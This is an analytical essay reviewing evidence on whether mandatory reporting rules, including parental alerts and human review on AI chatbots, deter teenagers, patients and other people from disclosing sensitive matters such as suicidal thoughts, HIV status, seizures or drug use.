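Many teenagers say they would tell a doctor less, or not go at all, if a parent might hear about it. When Texas and Connecticut changed their rules on parental consent, clinic visits changed as you would expect from those answers. Unlike an adult who fears the police, a teenager usually lives with the person who would receive the report, and that person may also be the one best placed to keep her safe.

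### A full promise and an honest one

The most useful experiment is a randomised trial with 562 pupils at three suburban high schools in California, reported in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford et al., 1997). Each pupil heard one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor, who either promised to keep everything confidential, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention confidentiality. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor. They made up 92% of the students in mandatory classes, so the trial included teenagers who rarely see a doctor as well as those who often do.

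| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Would come back | Would disclose sensitive matters |
|---|---|---|
| Promised it without exceptions | 72% | 46.5% (both promises combined) |
| Promised it with exceptions | 62% | 46.5% (both promises combined) |
| Nothing | 53% | 39% |

The promise with exceptions is the closest to what an AI company could honestly tell a teenager, that most of what she types stays private but some things may reach her parents. Willingness to return was ten percentage points lower among pupils given this promise than among those promised full confidentiality, and nine points higher than among those told nothing about confidentiality. With fewer than 200 pupils in each group, the nine-point difference could be due to chance.

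A chatbot's notice about alerts could lead a teenager to say less or more, depending on what she believed before she read it. If she assumed that nobody would see her chats, the notice takes her from something like a full promise of confidentiality to a conditional one, and she will probably say less. If she already suspected that her parents could read everything, learning that they see only a few serious alerts might lead her to say more. *The Influence of Confidentiality Conditions on the Amount of Self Disclosure*, an experiment that measured what young adolescents actually disclosed, found that most assumed confidentiality unless told otherwise. That makes the notice more likely to reduce disclosure than to increase it.

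The figure for disclosure combines the promises with and without exceptions, so it doesn't show whether the exceptions, which made pupils less willing to return, also made them less willing to disclose. More than half of the pupils were unwilling to disclose sensitive matters even after a doctor had promised confidentiality, so confidentiality is only part of the problem.

Teenagers may also think the exceptions to confidentiality are broader than they are. Jones and Boonstra (2004), in *Confidential Reproductive Health Services for Minors*, describe a small study in which high school students read a statement of conditional confidentiality. Afterwards, 62% still believed that a doctor would tell their parents about a sexually transmitted disease, and 13% believed this about contraception. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of minors, reports that young patients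 have some idea that limits exist but are unsure which topics a doctor may disclose. Most have never discussed confidentiality with the person treating their mental health.

Some teenagers respond by taking only certain problems to their doctor. *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of high school students, found that 86% of those with a regular doctor would see that doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would go there with questions about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs that they wanted to keep private. A doctor could easily miss this because many of these teenagers would still come in for physical illnesses.

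### What girls predicted and what clinics saw

Much of the other evidence on telling parents concerns contraception. For *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services* (2002), Reddy, Fleming and Swain surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin in the spring of 1999. They asked what the girls would do if the clinic had to tell parents that their daughters were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine per cent said they would stop using all the clinic's sexual health services, stop using some of them, or delay tests or treatment for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases.

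Eleven per cent of the girls would give up or delay those tests or treatment, even though the survey made clear that the rule would cover only contraceptives. Like the students who doubted the conditional promise, these girls expected a narrow rule to apply more widely than it did. But they had just read what the rule covered, so clearer wording can't fully solve the problem.

Opponents of Planned Parenthood called the study "seriously flawed". According to Baptist Press, they objected that Planned Parenthood had funded it, that it surveyed only the organisation's own clients, and that it ignored girls who were not yet sexually active. Leaving out those girls matters for predicting pregnancies, because a notification rule might change what they do. It matters less for measuring deterrence, because a rule can only deter people who would otherwise have come.

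Girls whose parents didn't know about their clinic visits were the most likely to say they would stop coming if the clinic had to tell their parents. In a later survey by the Guttmacher Institute, which researches reproductive health, 70% of these girls said so. In several of the older surveys that Jones and Boonstra review, slightly more than half of the girls said their parents already knew. Those parents would learn little from being notified, so their daughters had little reason to stay away. The same is probably true of chatbot alerts. They are most useful when parents have no idea that anything is wrong, but teenagers who have hidden a problem that well also have the strongest reason to avoid setting off an alert.

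In Texas, researchers could compare such answers with behaviour. In 2003 the state began to require parental consent for state-funded birth control. Researchers had used survey answers about what teenagers would do to forecast 8,265 additional unintended pregnancies in a year under the state's consent and reporting rules, according to SIECUS's *Researchers Estimate Public Costs Associated with Restricting Teens' Access to Confidential Health*. In *Does Parental Consent for Birth Control Affect Underage Pregnancy Rates?*, Girma and Paton (2013) compared changes in counties with and without state-funded clinics, weighting the data to make the two groups more alike. Teenagers' attendance at family planning clinics fell sharply, but underage pregnancies did not rise.

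So girls stayed away, as the surveys had indicated, but the predicted consequences did not follow. One likely reason is that the girls could go elsewhere. The Texas Observer (2003) reported that the rule exempted clinics that received federal family planning money and girls whose care Medicaid paid for. A girl who left a state-funded clinic for an exempt one would count as lost in the first clinic's records even though she was still getting contraceptives. Some girls may also have become more careful, though only 1% of those in the Guttmacher survey said they would stop having sex.

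In April 1998, the only public health clinic in McHenry County, Illinois, began requiring parental consent for prescription contraceptives. Over the next two years, Jones and Boonstra report, the proportion of births to women under 19 rose in the county and fell in similar counties nearby. This is only one county over two years, so chance could easily explain the difference. But it fits the idea that such a rule does more harm where teenagers have no other clinic to go to.

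The clearest change in behaviour came in Connecticut, which in October 1992 began letting minors be tested for HIV without parental consent. In the following year, minors' visits to testing sites rose by 44% and the number of tests they took rose by 104%, while testing fell among people aged 18 to 22, whom the change did not affect. Publicity alone is unlikely to have doubled the number of tests, though news of the law may have reminded some teenagers that they could be tested.

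All three places required parental consent, which lets a parent refuse. An alert informs a parent but doesn't let them veto the conversation that triggered it. It should therefore deter teenagers less than a consent requirement, unless they mainly fear their parents finding out.

### Software that reads pupils' school accounts

American schools already run something close to a chatbot alert system. Software from companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian, Bark and Securly runs in the background on school-issued devices and accounts and flags signs that pupils may harm themselves. Administrators who lacked money and staff turned to it during a youth suicide crisis, according to *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), a commentary from the policy research institute RAND. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, 87%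 of high school students said their school monitored what they did online. Only half of parents knew about the monitoring, according to CDT's *Hand in Hand*.

CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022) reports a survey of 400 students, 348 of whom said their school monitored them. Of those monitored, 48% agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew someone might be watching, and 78% said they were more careful about what they searched for. Of all 400 students, 29% used workarounds, such as a personal phone or search terms that would not set off a flag.

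These figures need caution because anyone who agreed that they held back also had to agree that monitoring was the reason. The question asked about thoughts in general, so it does not show how many pupils were hiding suicidal thoughts. Many pupils also have phones and may lose nothing by keeping quiet on a school laptop. In 2022 the share who said they held back was down from 58% the year before, although slightly more teachers reported monitoring, so pupils may get used to being watched.

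Besides worrying an adult, teenagers risk being disciplined, contacted by the police or outed. In the same study, 78% of teachers at monitoring schools said the software had flagged pupils for breaking disciplinary rules, while 54% said it had led to a referral to a counsellor, therapist or social worker. A pupil who types something alarming can't be sure whether it will lead to discipline or a referral. In CDT's *Out of Step* (2025), based on a survey in the summer of 2024, 20% of monitored students said the software had led the police to contact them or another student at their school, and 12% said it had revealed that they or another student were LGBTQ+. These are shares of students who knew of a case, and one well-known incident could account for hundreds of answers, so they are better evidence of how widely students hear about such cases than of how often they happen.

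### False alarms and useful ones

Alerts are common where reporters have been able to count them. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a news investigation, found that Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in one district, or about 10% of enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024. At one arts school in the district, about one in four pupils were flagged. But many teenagers are at risk. Campbell, Babb and colleagues, in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, cite a national survey in which 20% of high school students had seriously considered suicide. If the district is typical, flagging 10% of pupils would have missed about half of those at risk, even if every flag was correct.

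The number of false alerts is harder to establish. K-12 Dive reports that the people RAND interviewed for its review of these tools complained about the lack of research on the tools' accuracy. CDT cites an August 2025 Associated Press investigation into false alarms that had led schools to call students to the office and police to arrest some students.

A false alarm can also discourage a pupil from confiding in staff. *Orwell's Classroom*, a report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns against surveillance, describes a 13-year-old transgender student who wrote in a school assignment about a past suicide attempt and the therapy that followed. Gaggle's software flagged the assignment to school officials, who reacted as though he were in crisis. "I was trying to be vulnerable with this teacher," he said later.

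School staff see some value even in false alerts. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in the district with 2,200 flagged pupils, said they gave her a reason to meet students she might not otherwise have got to know. In CDT's 2022 survey, a third of monitored pupils said that a counsellor, teacher or other adult had contacted them or someone they knew about mental health concerns raised by the software. Some of those conversations must have helped, but no independent study has shown that the software reduces suicides, and RAND's review found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, according to The Independent. RAND still considers the tools potentially useful and advises schools to tell pupils and parents about them, which is fair to the pupils but will also remind them to be careful.

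### The case for telling parents

Parents are responsible for their children in a way that no school or AI company is. Jones and Boonstra explain that American law generally gives parents authority over a child's medical decisions, on the principle that young people lack the maturity to decide for themselves. Wendy Wright of Concerned Women for America, a conservative group, complained to MDedge that policymakers were treating parents as "a suspect class". Most parents do want to protect their children, and they can remove a weapon, stay with the child overnight or drive to a hospital, none of which a company's reviewers can do.

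Two deaths support this argument. The 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 had confided in ChatGPT before his death. Campbell and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who killed himself after frequent conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, during which he seems to have withdrawn from his family. In both cases, the conversations contained signs of danger that could have prompted a warning to the parents. Nobody can know whether a warning would have saved either boy, but it would have given their parents a chance to intervene.

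Teenagers largely accept this reasoning for crises. In 2022, CDT asked pupils whom a school should contact if its software detected a possible mental health emergency, and let them choose more than one answer. Fifty-nine per cent chose a parent, as did 65% of parents. The same share of pupils chose a school counsellor, and only 14% chose the police. However, they were judging what a school should do about a pupil in danger, who might be somebody else. They may approve of the rule and still not speak freely under it, like the abuse survivors who supported reporting laws but avoided the shelters those laws covered.

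### When home is the danger

Lawmakers have also recognised that parents are sometimes the wrong people to tell. Every American state lets most minors consent to tests and treatment for sexually transmitted diseases, because some would go without if they needed a parent's permission. Rachel Goeres of Planned Parenthood in San Antonio told the Texas Observer about a father who had already thrown one daughter out of the house and who brandished a shotgun when he learned that her sister was having sex.

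A minority of teenagers live in such homes, but they make up a larger share of those who keep secrets. NARAL, which campaigns for abortion rights, cites a finding that 30% of minors who did not tell a parent about their abortion had experienced violence in the family, or feared violence or being forced to leave home. The other 70% had milder reasons. A system that notifies every parent can't distinguish a girl who dreads her mother's disappointment from a girl whose father beats her unless she discloses it, and she may not if she knows her parents will be alerted.

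For LGBTQ+ teenagers, the risk includes being outed. In CDT's 2022 survey, 29% of LGBTQ+ students at monitored schools said the software had outed them or someone they knew, though only 78 such students answered. Among all students, about one in ten thought a school that discovered a student was LGBTQ+ should tell the parents, while 59% wanted parents told about a mental health crisis. But the two often come up in the same conversation. A boy who is suicidal because he is gay and expects his father to find out cannot easily explain why he is suicidal without revealing that he is gay.

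OpenAI's alerts don't give parents a full transcript, which should keep some of what a teenager wrote private, but a parent could still demand to see the phone. It would be safer to let teenagers who say they are afraid of someone at home have the alert sent to another adult. Pupils chose a school counsellor as often as a parent, which suggests that many would accept this.

### What to expect from chatbot alerts

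Parent alerts on ChatGPT and Meta AI are recent, and nobody seems to have published a study of how teenagers respond to them. They could affect many teenagers. A Pew survey found that 12% of American teenagers had used chatbots for advice or emotional support (*More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*, The New York Times, 2026). *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that many young people also turn to chatbots after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones.

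Some teenagers who learn of the alerts will probably say less about suicide, and most of these will probably be teenagers whose parents don't already know. The trial, the clinic surveys and the answers about school software all support this prediction, but we can only guess at the size of the effect. A natural starting figure is the ten-point gap between a full and a conditional promise of confidentiality, but it measures whether pupils in the 1990s would return to a doctor they had heard on tape. The effect could be larger with a chatbot, because it is easier to abandon than a doctor, or smaller, because teenagers can more easily forget that anyone might be watching.

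Teenagers will probably also hold back on subjects that would never trigger an alert. Girls in Wisconsin said they would delay tests that the proposed rule did not cover, and students who read a conditional promise of confidentiality still expected doctors to report infections. A teenager who knows only that the app "tells your parents things" may stop asking it about sex, drugs or a violent boyfriend. Telling teenagers plainly what doesn't trigger an alert should help somewhat.

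Many teenagers will find a way round the alerts before they stop disclosing risk. Campbell and colleagues note that adolescents commonly ask about an invented friend when they mean themselves, which may keep a system from recognising the danger. Others can open a second account or use an app their parents have never heard of. The Texas result gives some hope that people who leave one service find another, but an exempt clinic offered much the same care as the clinic it replaced. A teenager who leaves ChatGPT, however, may end up with a companion bot that has no safeguards, and her parents, receiving no alerts, may believe she is fine.

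## What do people do when a diagnosis goes to the authorities?

In most of the American states studied, people kept taking HIV tests after health departments began collecting the names of those who tested positive, although many had said in surveys that they would not. Drivers with epilepsy, pregnant women who use drugs and pilots seem to withhold information more often, and they can lose a licence, a child or a career if they are reported.

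### HIV tests before and after named reporting

Health departments wanted names to track the epidemic and help warn sexual partners. In the CDC's nine-state survey, the prospect of named reporting cut the share of people who expected to take a test from 72% to 61%. Allyn Nakashima and colleagues at the CDC measured what people did by counting tests at publicly funded sites in six states for a year before and a year after each state adopted named reporting.

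The number of HIV tests rose by 16% in Nebraska, 21% in New Jersey, 48% in Nevada and 63% in Tennessee. It fell by 2% in Michigan and about 10% in Louisiana, but testing in both states was already declining. The 1998 California Healthline news report *HIV/AIDS* says the researchers judged the effect of named reporting to be "small".

Testing fell among some of the people with most reason to worry, which the totals don't show. In Tennessee, where total testing rose steeply, tests among men who have sex with men fell by 4%. Tests among people who inject drugs fell by a third in Michigan and by 15% in Louisiana, though they rose in three other states. With so many groups and states to compare, chance alone would produce a few falls. Some of the increases look odd too. Tests among at-risk heterosexuals in Tennessee rose sevenfold in a year, which suggests that clinics changed whom they tested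 or how they recorded risk. A simple before-and-after count can't separate such changes from the effect of the law.

In September 1991 North Carolina restricted anonymous HIV testing to 18 of its 100 counties, so people elsewhere had to give their names. Hertz-Picciotto, Lee and Hoyo (1996), in *HIV test-seeking before and after the restriction of anonymous testing*, found that tests rose by 64% in the counties that kept the anonymous option and by 44% in the others. If testing would otherwise have grown equally fast everywhere, the restriction cut the number of tests in the counties that lost the option by about 12%. The gap was widest among adolescents and among African Americans and other non-white residents.

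That 12% may overstate how many people went untested. Someone who drove to the next county for an anonymous test would lower one county's count and raise the other's. The researchers also had only four months of data from before the change and warn that differences in AIDS awareness or repeat testing could explain the gap. Still, this is the best evidence that removing anonymity deters some people from testing.

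The ACLU gave the CDC more alarming figures. It said testing among gay men in South Carolina fell by 51% after the state ended anonymous testing. It also cited a survey in which people in name-reporting states had an average CD4 count of 225 when they tested positive, compared with 304 elsewhere. CD4 cells are the immune cells that HIV destroys, so the lower count suggests people were testing later in the disease. California Healthline reports that people who tested anonymously learned of their infection an average of 528 days earlier than those who gave their names.

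Named reporting may lead people to delay testing, and a yearly count can easily miss this because a late test still counts as a test. But people who seek out an anonymous test may be more alert to their health in general, and states that adopted named reporting differed from the others in many ways, so neither comparison shows that the reporting rule caused the delay.

New York adopted reporting of HIV cases by name in June 2000, with far more cases than most of the states studied earlier. *The effect of name-based reporting and partner notification on HIV testing* (Tesoriero, Battles and colleagues, 2008) found no fall in testing at public sites, among Medicaid patients or during pregnancy. Of 761 people at high risk interviewed for the study, 5.1% said worry about named reporting was a reason they had avoided or delayed a test, and only one person called it the most important reason.

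New York had kept anonymous testing, so people who feared being put on the list could still find out whether they had HIV. Anonymous tests at public sites fell, though we might expect them to rise if the law had frightened people. Clinic staff attributed the fall to a growing choice of other places to test. The study's records covered only about 22% of all HIV tests in the state and left out private doctors, so it could have missed changes in behaviour among those doctors' patients.

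Named reporting may also have helped less than its supporters hoped. UCSF (1999) describes research in which people who tested anonymously told an average of four partners about their infection. The average was the same for people whose names went to the state, even counting the partners health officials had contacted.

### Why people didn't do what they said

The survey and the test counts seem to disagree because few people knew the rule. The drop from 72% to 61% is a relative fall of 15%. If only the 19% who knew that their state collected names stayed away at that rate, testing would fall by about 3%. A fall that small would be undetectable in Nakashima's data, where yearly changes ranged from -10% to +63%.

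Asking people whether a reporting rule would deter them also focuses their attention on the rule, whereas someone deciding whether to take a test has other worries. Among the people in the CDC survey who had never been tested, 25% said their main reason was fear of learning they were infected, and 2% said it was worry that their name would be reported. People who already avoid testing because they fear the result will stay away with or without a reporting rule.

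Some of the fear isn't about the law itself. In New York, the odds of citing worry about names going to the government were almost five times as high among people who had never been tested as among others. Yet only 12.3% of those never tested knew that the state collected names. They may have distrusted the government in general, in which case repealing the reporting law would have done little for them.

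*Nondisclosure prosecutions and population health outcomes* examined HIV testing and diagnoses in Ottawa after the media publicised the prosecution of someone for not telling partners about an HIV infection. It found no significant change in either among men who have sex with men. Some of the 27 local men interviewed, however, believed that the health department openly gave the police information about people with HIV. One city's figures could easily hide a modest drop in testing, and the interviews may be better evidence of what the men would tell a nurse than of whether they would see one.

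People don't always exaggerate how a rule will affect them. Far more soldiers hid psychological symptoms on an official form than said they were uncomfortable answering it honestly. People may overestimate how often they would avoid a service and underestimate how often they would be less than honest once there. An HIV test leaves little room for dishonesty, since the result doesn't depend on what the patient says.

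### Drivers who hide their seizures

Epilepsy is different because a doctor usually learns about a seizure from the patient. California requires doctors to report patients who have lapses of consciousness, and the state may then suspend their driving licences. Kamala Rodrigues, a neurologist, sent an anonymous survey to all 402 adult patients of Stanford's epilepsy clinic and got 207 replies. According to the American Academy of Neurology's *Mandatory Reporting of Seizures Can Have Negative Impact* (2003), 8.6% of those who answered the question said they had hidden seizures from their doctor for fear of losing their licence, and 19% said they had considered it.

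These patients were admitting to something they had done, so the figure is better evidence than a forecast. It probably underestimates concealment among people with epilepsy, because anyone who avoided the clinic never received the survey. Half of the patients didn't reply, and they might have been either more or less candid than those who did. The survey also lacks a comparison with patients in a state that leaves reporting to the doctor.

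*Seizures, Driver Licensure, and Medical Reporting Update* (Tolchin, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) reviews other studies that make that comparison, on behalf of the American Academy of Neurology and two epilepsy organisations. Where doctors must report, more patients admit withholding medical information and more drive without a licence, but the risk of a crash is no lower. The review also cites an Australian survey in which a significant minority of drivers would lie or shop around for a doctor to avoid a report. It recommends that the law allow doctors to report unsafe drivers but not require them to.

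If a patient hides her seizures, her doctor won't know to adjust drugs that seem to be working, and she may keep driving with seizures that treatment might have stopped. Rodrigues thought that mandatory reporting could increase the danger to the public for this reason. Four out of five of her patients said they would stop driving after a seizure whether or not the law required doctors to report it. But they were only saying what they intended to do, and Tolchin and colleagues note that many drivers with seizures disregard legal restrictions.

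### What a doctor's warning did in Ontario

The largest study of reported drivers had much more favourable results. In Ontario, doctors must report patients whose condition may make driving dangerous, and since 2006 the province has paid them $36.25 per case. The government then sends the patient a warning letter. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues followed 100,075 warned patients with conditions including epilepsy, dementia, alcoholism and sleep disorders. According to DynaMed's *Physicians' Warnings to Unfit Drivers May Reduce Emergency Department Visits for Accidents*, the patients' annual rate of emergency department visits for crashes in which they were driving fell from 4.76 per 1,000 before the warning to 2.73 per 1,000 in the year after it.

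That is a fall of about 43%, though the warned patients still crashed more often than other drivers. The warnings had no effect on crashes when the patient wasn't driving, which suggests that the patients drove less or took more care. *Warnings to at-risk drivers reduce vehicle crashes* (Emery, 2012) reports that only 10% to 30% of the warned patients lost their licences, so some must have responded to the warning itself.

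The warnings also damaged some patients' relationships with their doctors. Visits to the doctor who had issued the warning fell by about 0.66 per patient over the following year, or roughly 30% according to Gallardo (2012), in *When physicians report unfit drivers, crash rates go down, study shows*. Redelmeier told CityNews (2012) that about one patient in ten never went back. But Emery reports that patients did not see doctors less often overall. Most of those who left seem to have switched to another doctor, even though the warning went with them in their records. They may have been angry, or wanted a doctor who had not yet reported them.

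Emergency visits for depression rose from about 19 to 24 per 1,000 patients a year. A later study, *Physician Warnings in Psychiatry and the Risk of Road Trauma* (Lustig et al., 2016), followed 23,145 Ontarians with psychiatric conditions such as schizophrenia and addiction. Their psychiatric hospital admissions roughly doubled after a warning, from 147 to 289 per 1,000 patients a year. Patients who stop driving can be cut off from friends and treatment, and those who feel betrayed may stop taking their medicine. But doctors are also more likely to issue a warning when a patient is getting worse, and that patient might have been admitted anyway.

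The same problem affects the crash figures. The psychiatric patients had 655 crashes in the year before the warning and 189 in the year after, a fall of 71%. But many doctors probably gave the warning because the patient was going through a dangerous spell, which might have passed without it. Lustig and colleagues sensibly excluded the year before the warning and used the three years before that as their baseline, which reduced the fall to 31%.

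Warnings can prevent crashes, yet places that require doctors to report have no fewer crashes, partly because doctors seldom comply. Lustig and colleagues say that Ontario's doctors report fewer than 5% of eligible patients. If a warning cuts crashes by 43% among the people who get one, but only 5% of those who should get one do, crashes in the whole group fall by about 2%. That drop would be hard to detect by comparing states, and a little extra concealment could cancel it out.

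Redelmeier could only study patients whom a doctor had reported, so his results don't cover people who never told a doctor about their seizures. Alice Pomidor, a geriatrician in Florida who thought the fall in crashes "quite impressive", told Emery that doctors fear patients will stop telling them the truth if they "rat out" one of them. A warning may well help the person who receives it while the rule behind it deters other patients from telling their doctors about their symptoms.

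California might have produced better evidence. A 2024 bill would have left reporting to doctors' discretion and required an evaluation of the new system (Soldani, 2024, *Medical Board of California Opposes Law to Loosen Physician Reporting Requirements*). The state's medical board opposed it, and the reporting requirement was still in force in August 2026 (Public.Law, *Health and Safety Code section 103900*).

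### Pregnant women who use drugs

A pregnant woman who tells a midwife that she uses opioids may lose the baby to child protection services, and in some states she has risked prison. In 1989 a public hospital in Charleston, South Carolina, began testing some pregnant patients for cocaine and passing results to the police. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that such tests were unconstitutional searches if the women had not consented. In 2014 Tennessee passed a law that let prosecutors charge a woman with assault if her drug use harmed her newborn. Completing treatment was a defense, but places were scarce. The state let the law lapse in 2016.

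Laura Faherty and colleagues (2019) studied about 4.6 million births in eight states for neonatal abstinence syndrome, the withdrawal symptoms that babies can have after exposure to opioids in the womb. Once a state treated drug use in pregnancy as a crime, child abuse or grounds for detaining the woman, the odds of the syndrome were about a third higher than without such a policy. Policies that only required professionals to report suspected drug use had no clear association with the syndrome.

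This is what we would expect if punishment drove women away from care, but the study didn't measure whether women stayed away or what they told anyone. States may also have passed punitive laws because opioid use was already getting worse. The syndrome is an imperfect measure of harm, because methadone, a standard treatment for opioid addiction in pregnancy, can cause it too. A policy that brought more women into treatment might not lower the rate.

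*State-Created Fetal Harm* (2021), by Meghan Boone and Benjamin McMichael, found that women received less prenatal care and more babies died while Tennessee's law was in force. This comes closer to showing that women avoided care, though the law lasted only two years in one state. Together, the two studies give fairly good reason to think that threatening these women with punishment does harm, but they don't show how much of that harm comes from women keeping quiet.

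### Pilots and their two kinds of secret

American pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and a diagnosis such as depression can ground them for months or end their careers. William Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 pilots about what they had done to protect their certificates. About 56% reported at least one form of avoidance, which could mean consulting a doctor informally, leaving something off a health questionnaire or not seeking care for a symptom. Pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and the total includes pilots who had only talked informally with a friend who is a doctor as well as those who had hidden an illness. Even so, the figure is far above the 8.6% of Stanford's epilepsy patients who had concealed seizures.

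The same pilots have a reason to report their mistakes. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, started a reporting scheme, but it handed the scheme to the space agency NASA because pilots distrusted a regulator that could punish them. Since 1976 NASA has run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of errors and near misses and removes names before sharing them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her certificate, even if it later learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years cannot use it.

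The system has received more than two million reports, but that doesn't prove that the protection caused pilots to report. Pilots also report to make flying safer, and nobody withdrew the protection in some places for comparison. Still, the protection gives pilots a self-interested reason to report an error, because hiding it is riskier when someone else may have noticed it. Pilots with an illness that nobody else knows about are safer hiding it.

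### What seems to govern the size of the effect

The consequences of being reported are probably the most important influence. In the nine-state survey, 73% said they would take an HIV test if the health department received a code in place of a name, almost the same as the 72% who would do so with no reporting at all. Being identifiable was what put people off. Consequences seem to have mattered to Stanford's patients too. Among those who had already had a licence suspended for medical reasons, 34% had concealed seizures or considered it, compared with 15% of the others. They knew what a suspension was like, although they may also have had more seizures to hide.

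The effect of certainty is harder to judge, because none of these studies varied the chance of a report while keeping everything else the same. Low awareness of the HIV rules made a report seem unlikely, and low compliance among Ontario's doctors made one unlikely in fact. Patients still came to the clinics under both rules. At the Maryland clinic for sexual offenders, where a report was almost certain and could lead to prison, disclosures stopped. But prison is also much worse than a letter about one's driving, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the certainty mattered.

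Whether people can get the same help elsewhere changes what they are comparing. The inequality used earlier, *R* + *pV* > 0, counts silence as zero. If another clinic offers help worth *A* without a report, a person tells the first clinic only when

*R* + *pV* > *A*

When an anonymous HIV test is available nearby, *A* is nearly as large as *R*, so even a mild dislike of being on a list is enough to send someone there. That person leaves the first clinic but still gets tested. Ontario's drivers could change doctors, but only after being reported. A pregnant woman who fears every hospital in the state has no equivalent alternative, so a rule that deters her is likely to leave her without care.

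People also disclose more readily when they benefit from it. A patient with epilepsy needs to describe her seizures to get the right drugs, which may be why most of the Stanford patients told the truth despite the risk to their licences. The aviation scheme adds a benefit by protecting people who report. Tennessee tried something similar with its treatment defence, but a woman had to risk a charge before she could find out whether it would work.

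All of this is inferred from a few cases that differ in several of these respects at once. Named HIV reporting may have had a small effect because the consequences were mild, because the public didn't know about the rule, or because anonymous clinics were available, and we can't tell which from the data. The studies also measured different things. The HIV studies mostly counted people who came for a test, while Rodrigues asked patients who had already come what they had hidden. A count of appointments at the Stanford clinic would have missed this concealment, because the patients who hid seizures still came.

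## Would AI users be deterred more or less than patients?

For now, a reporting rule probably deters a smaller share of AI users than of patients, mainly because few users know that a company may report them. Those who do know may react more strongly than patients would. Many chose a chatbot because no person was listening, and they can quickly switch to another one. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that told users about a reporting rule and then measured what they disclosed, so this comparison relies on studies of related questions.

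### What people at risk want from a chatbot

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults who used AI, most of whom were also patients, with 71.3% in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. Respondents had often turned to a chatbot to avoid telling a person. Their most common reason was not wanting to burden anyone, ahead of fear of judgement or misunderstanding (53.0%) and the cost of professional help (30.7%). Fear of what telling a professional might lead to was less common than all three.

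These reasons suggest that people will mind different kinds of escalation. Someone who fears a hospital would dread a police referral, while someone who wants to spare her mother would dread an alert to her mother. The alert looks like the gentler option, but about three times as many people gave the second kind of reason as the first. OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids the problem for adults by leaving the choice to them, but a user who doesn't want to burden anyone may never name a contact.

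The researchers also scored how participants ranked six possible replies to a suicidal user, with 1 as the best rank. Three replies continued the conversation, and three offered crisis resources or a handoff to a person. The score is the average rank of the conversational replies minus the average rank of the other three, so a positive score means that the participant preferred resources or a handoff. Someone who ranked all three of those replies at the top would score 5 − 2 = +3, and someone who ranked them all at the bottom would score −3.

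The average score was +1.30 among participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. So participants least likely to need an escalation favoured it on average, but those most likely to trigger one were neutral. If people who don't want an escalation also hide things to avoid one, a reporting rule would be most likely to deter the people at highest risk from disclosing it.

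The study didn't vary any reporting rule, and none of the six replies involved telling the police or a relative without the user's consent. Participants judged what they would like a chatbot to say, which may have little to do with what they would tell it. Still, out of seven qualities in a chatbot's response, they rated openness about the limits of privacy second, behind honesty about uncertainty and limitations, and emotional warmth last.

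People who would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may care more than most about anonymity. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help. They were less inclined to tell a chatbot than friends, family or professionals. Those more inclined to use a chatbot were also more inclined to use anonymous online sources, but no more inclined to seek help from friends and family or from professionals as a group. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and people reported only their intentions. If the pattern holds, a rule that makes chatbots less anonymous would deter the people who use them for this purpose.

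### The advantage of having nobody listen

People have long told computers things they would not tell a person. For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults to talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, which asked about things like how well they slept. The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated, and told the others that a woman in the next room was operating it and could see and hear them. A person did operate the interviewer in some sessions, regardless of what participants had been told.

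Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged and made less effort to look good. Their average fear score was 16.5, compared with 18.6 among those who believed a person was in control. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, calculated from the means and margins of error, although the paper reports an effect almost twice as large. Whether a person was actually in control made no difference to either result, so the differences came from what participants believed. One participant who had heard about the operator complained afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

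Human review of flagged chats means that a person may read what a user writes. That should remove some of a chatbot's advantage over a therapist in drawing out disclosures, even if no reviewer ever contacts anyone. Patients don't face this change, because they know from the start that a person is listening. This difference is the best experimental reason to expect that learning of the policy would deter AI users more than patients.

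The comparison has limits. The operator watched live, whereas a company's reviewer reads later and only if the system flags the conversation. The researchers told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity, so the experiment tested the effect of a listener without the threat of consequences. It also measured how people felt, not how much they revealed. Finally, the researchers dropped dozens of participants who were wrong afterwards about who had controlled the interviewer, so the results describe people who had taken in what they were told, whereas many chatbot users will never take in a notice.

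In a related study led by Lucas, people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing, according to USC Today, her university's news site. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, later found that soldiers back from Afghanistan reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on the official form linked to their military records. That fits the army surveys in which soldiers hid suicidal thoughts once their answers went on file. But the virtual interviewer also nodded and asked follow-up questions, which a form can't do, so the record may explain only part of the gap.

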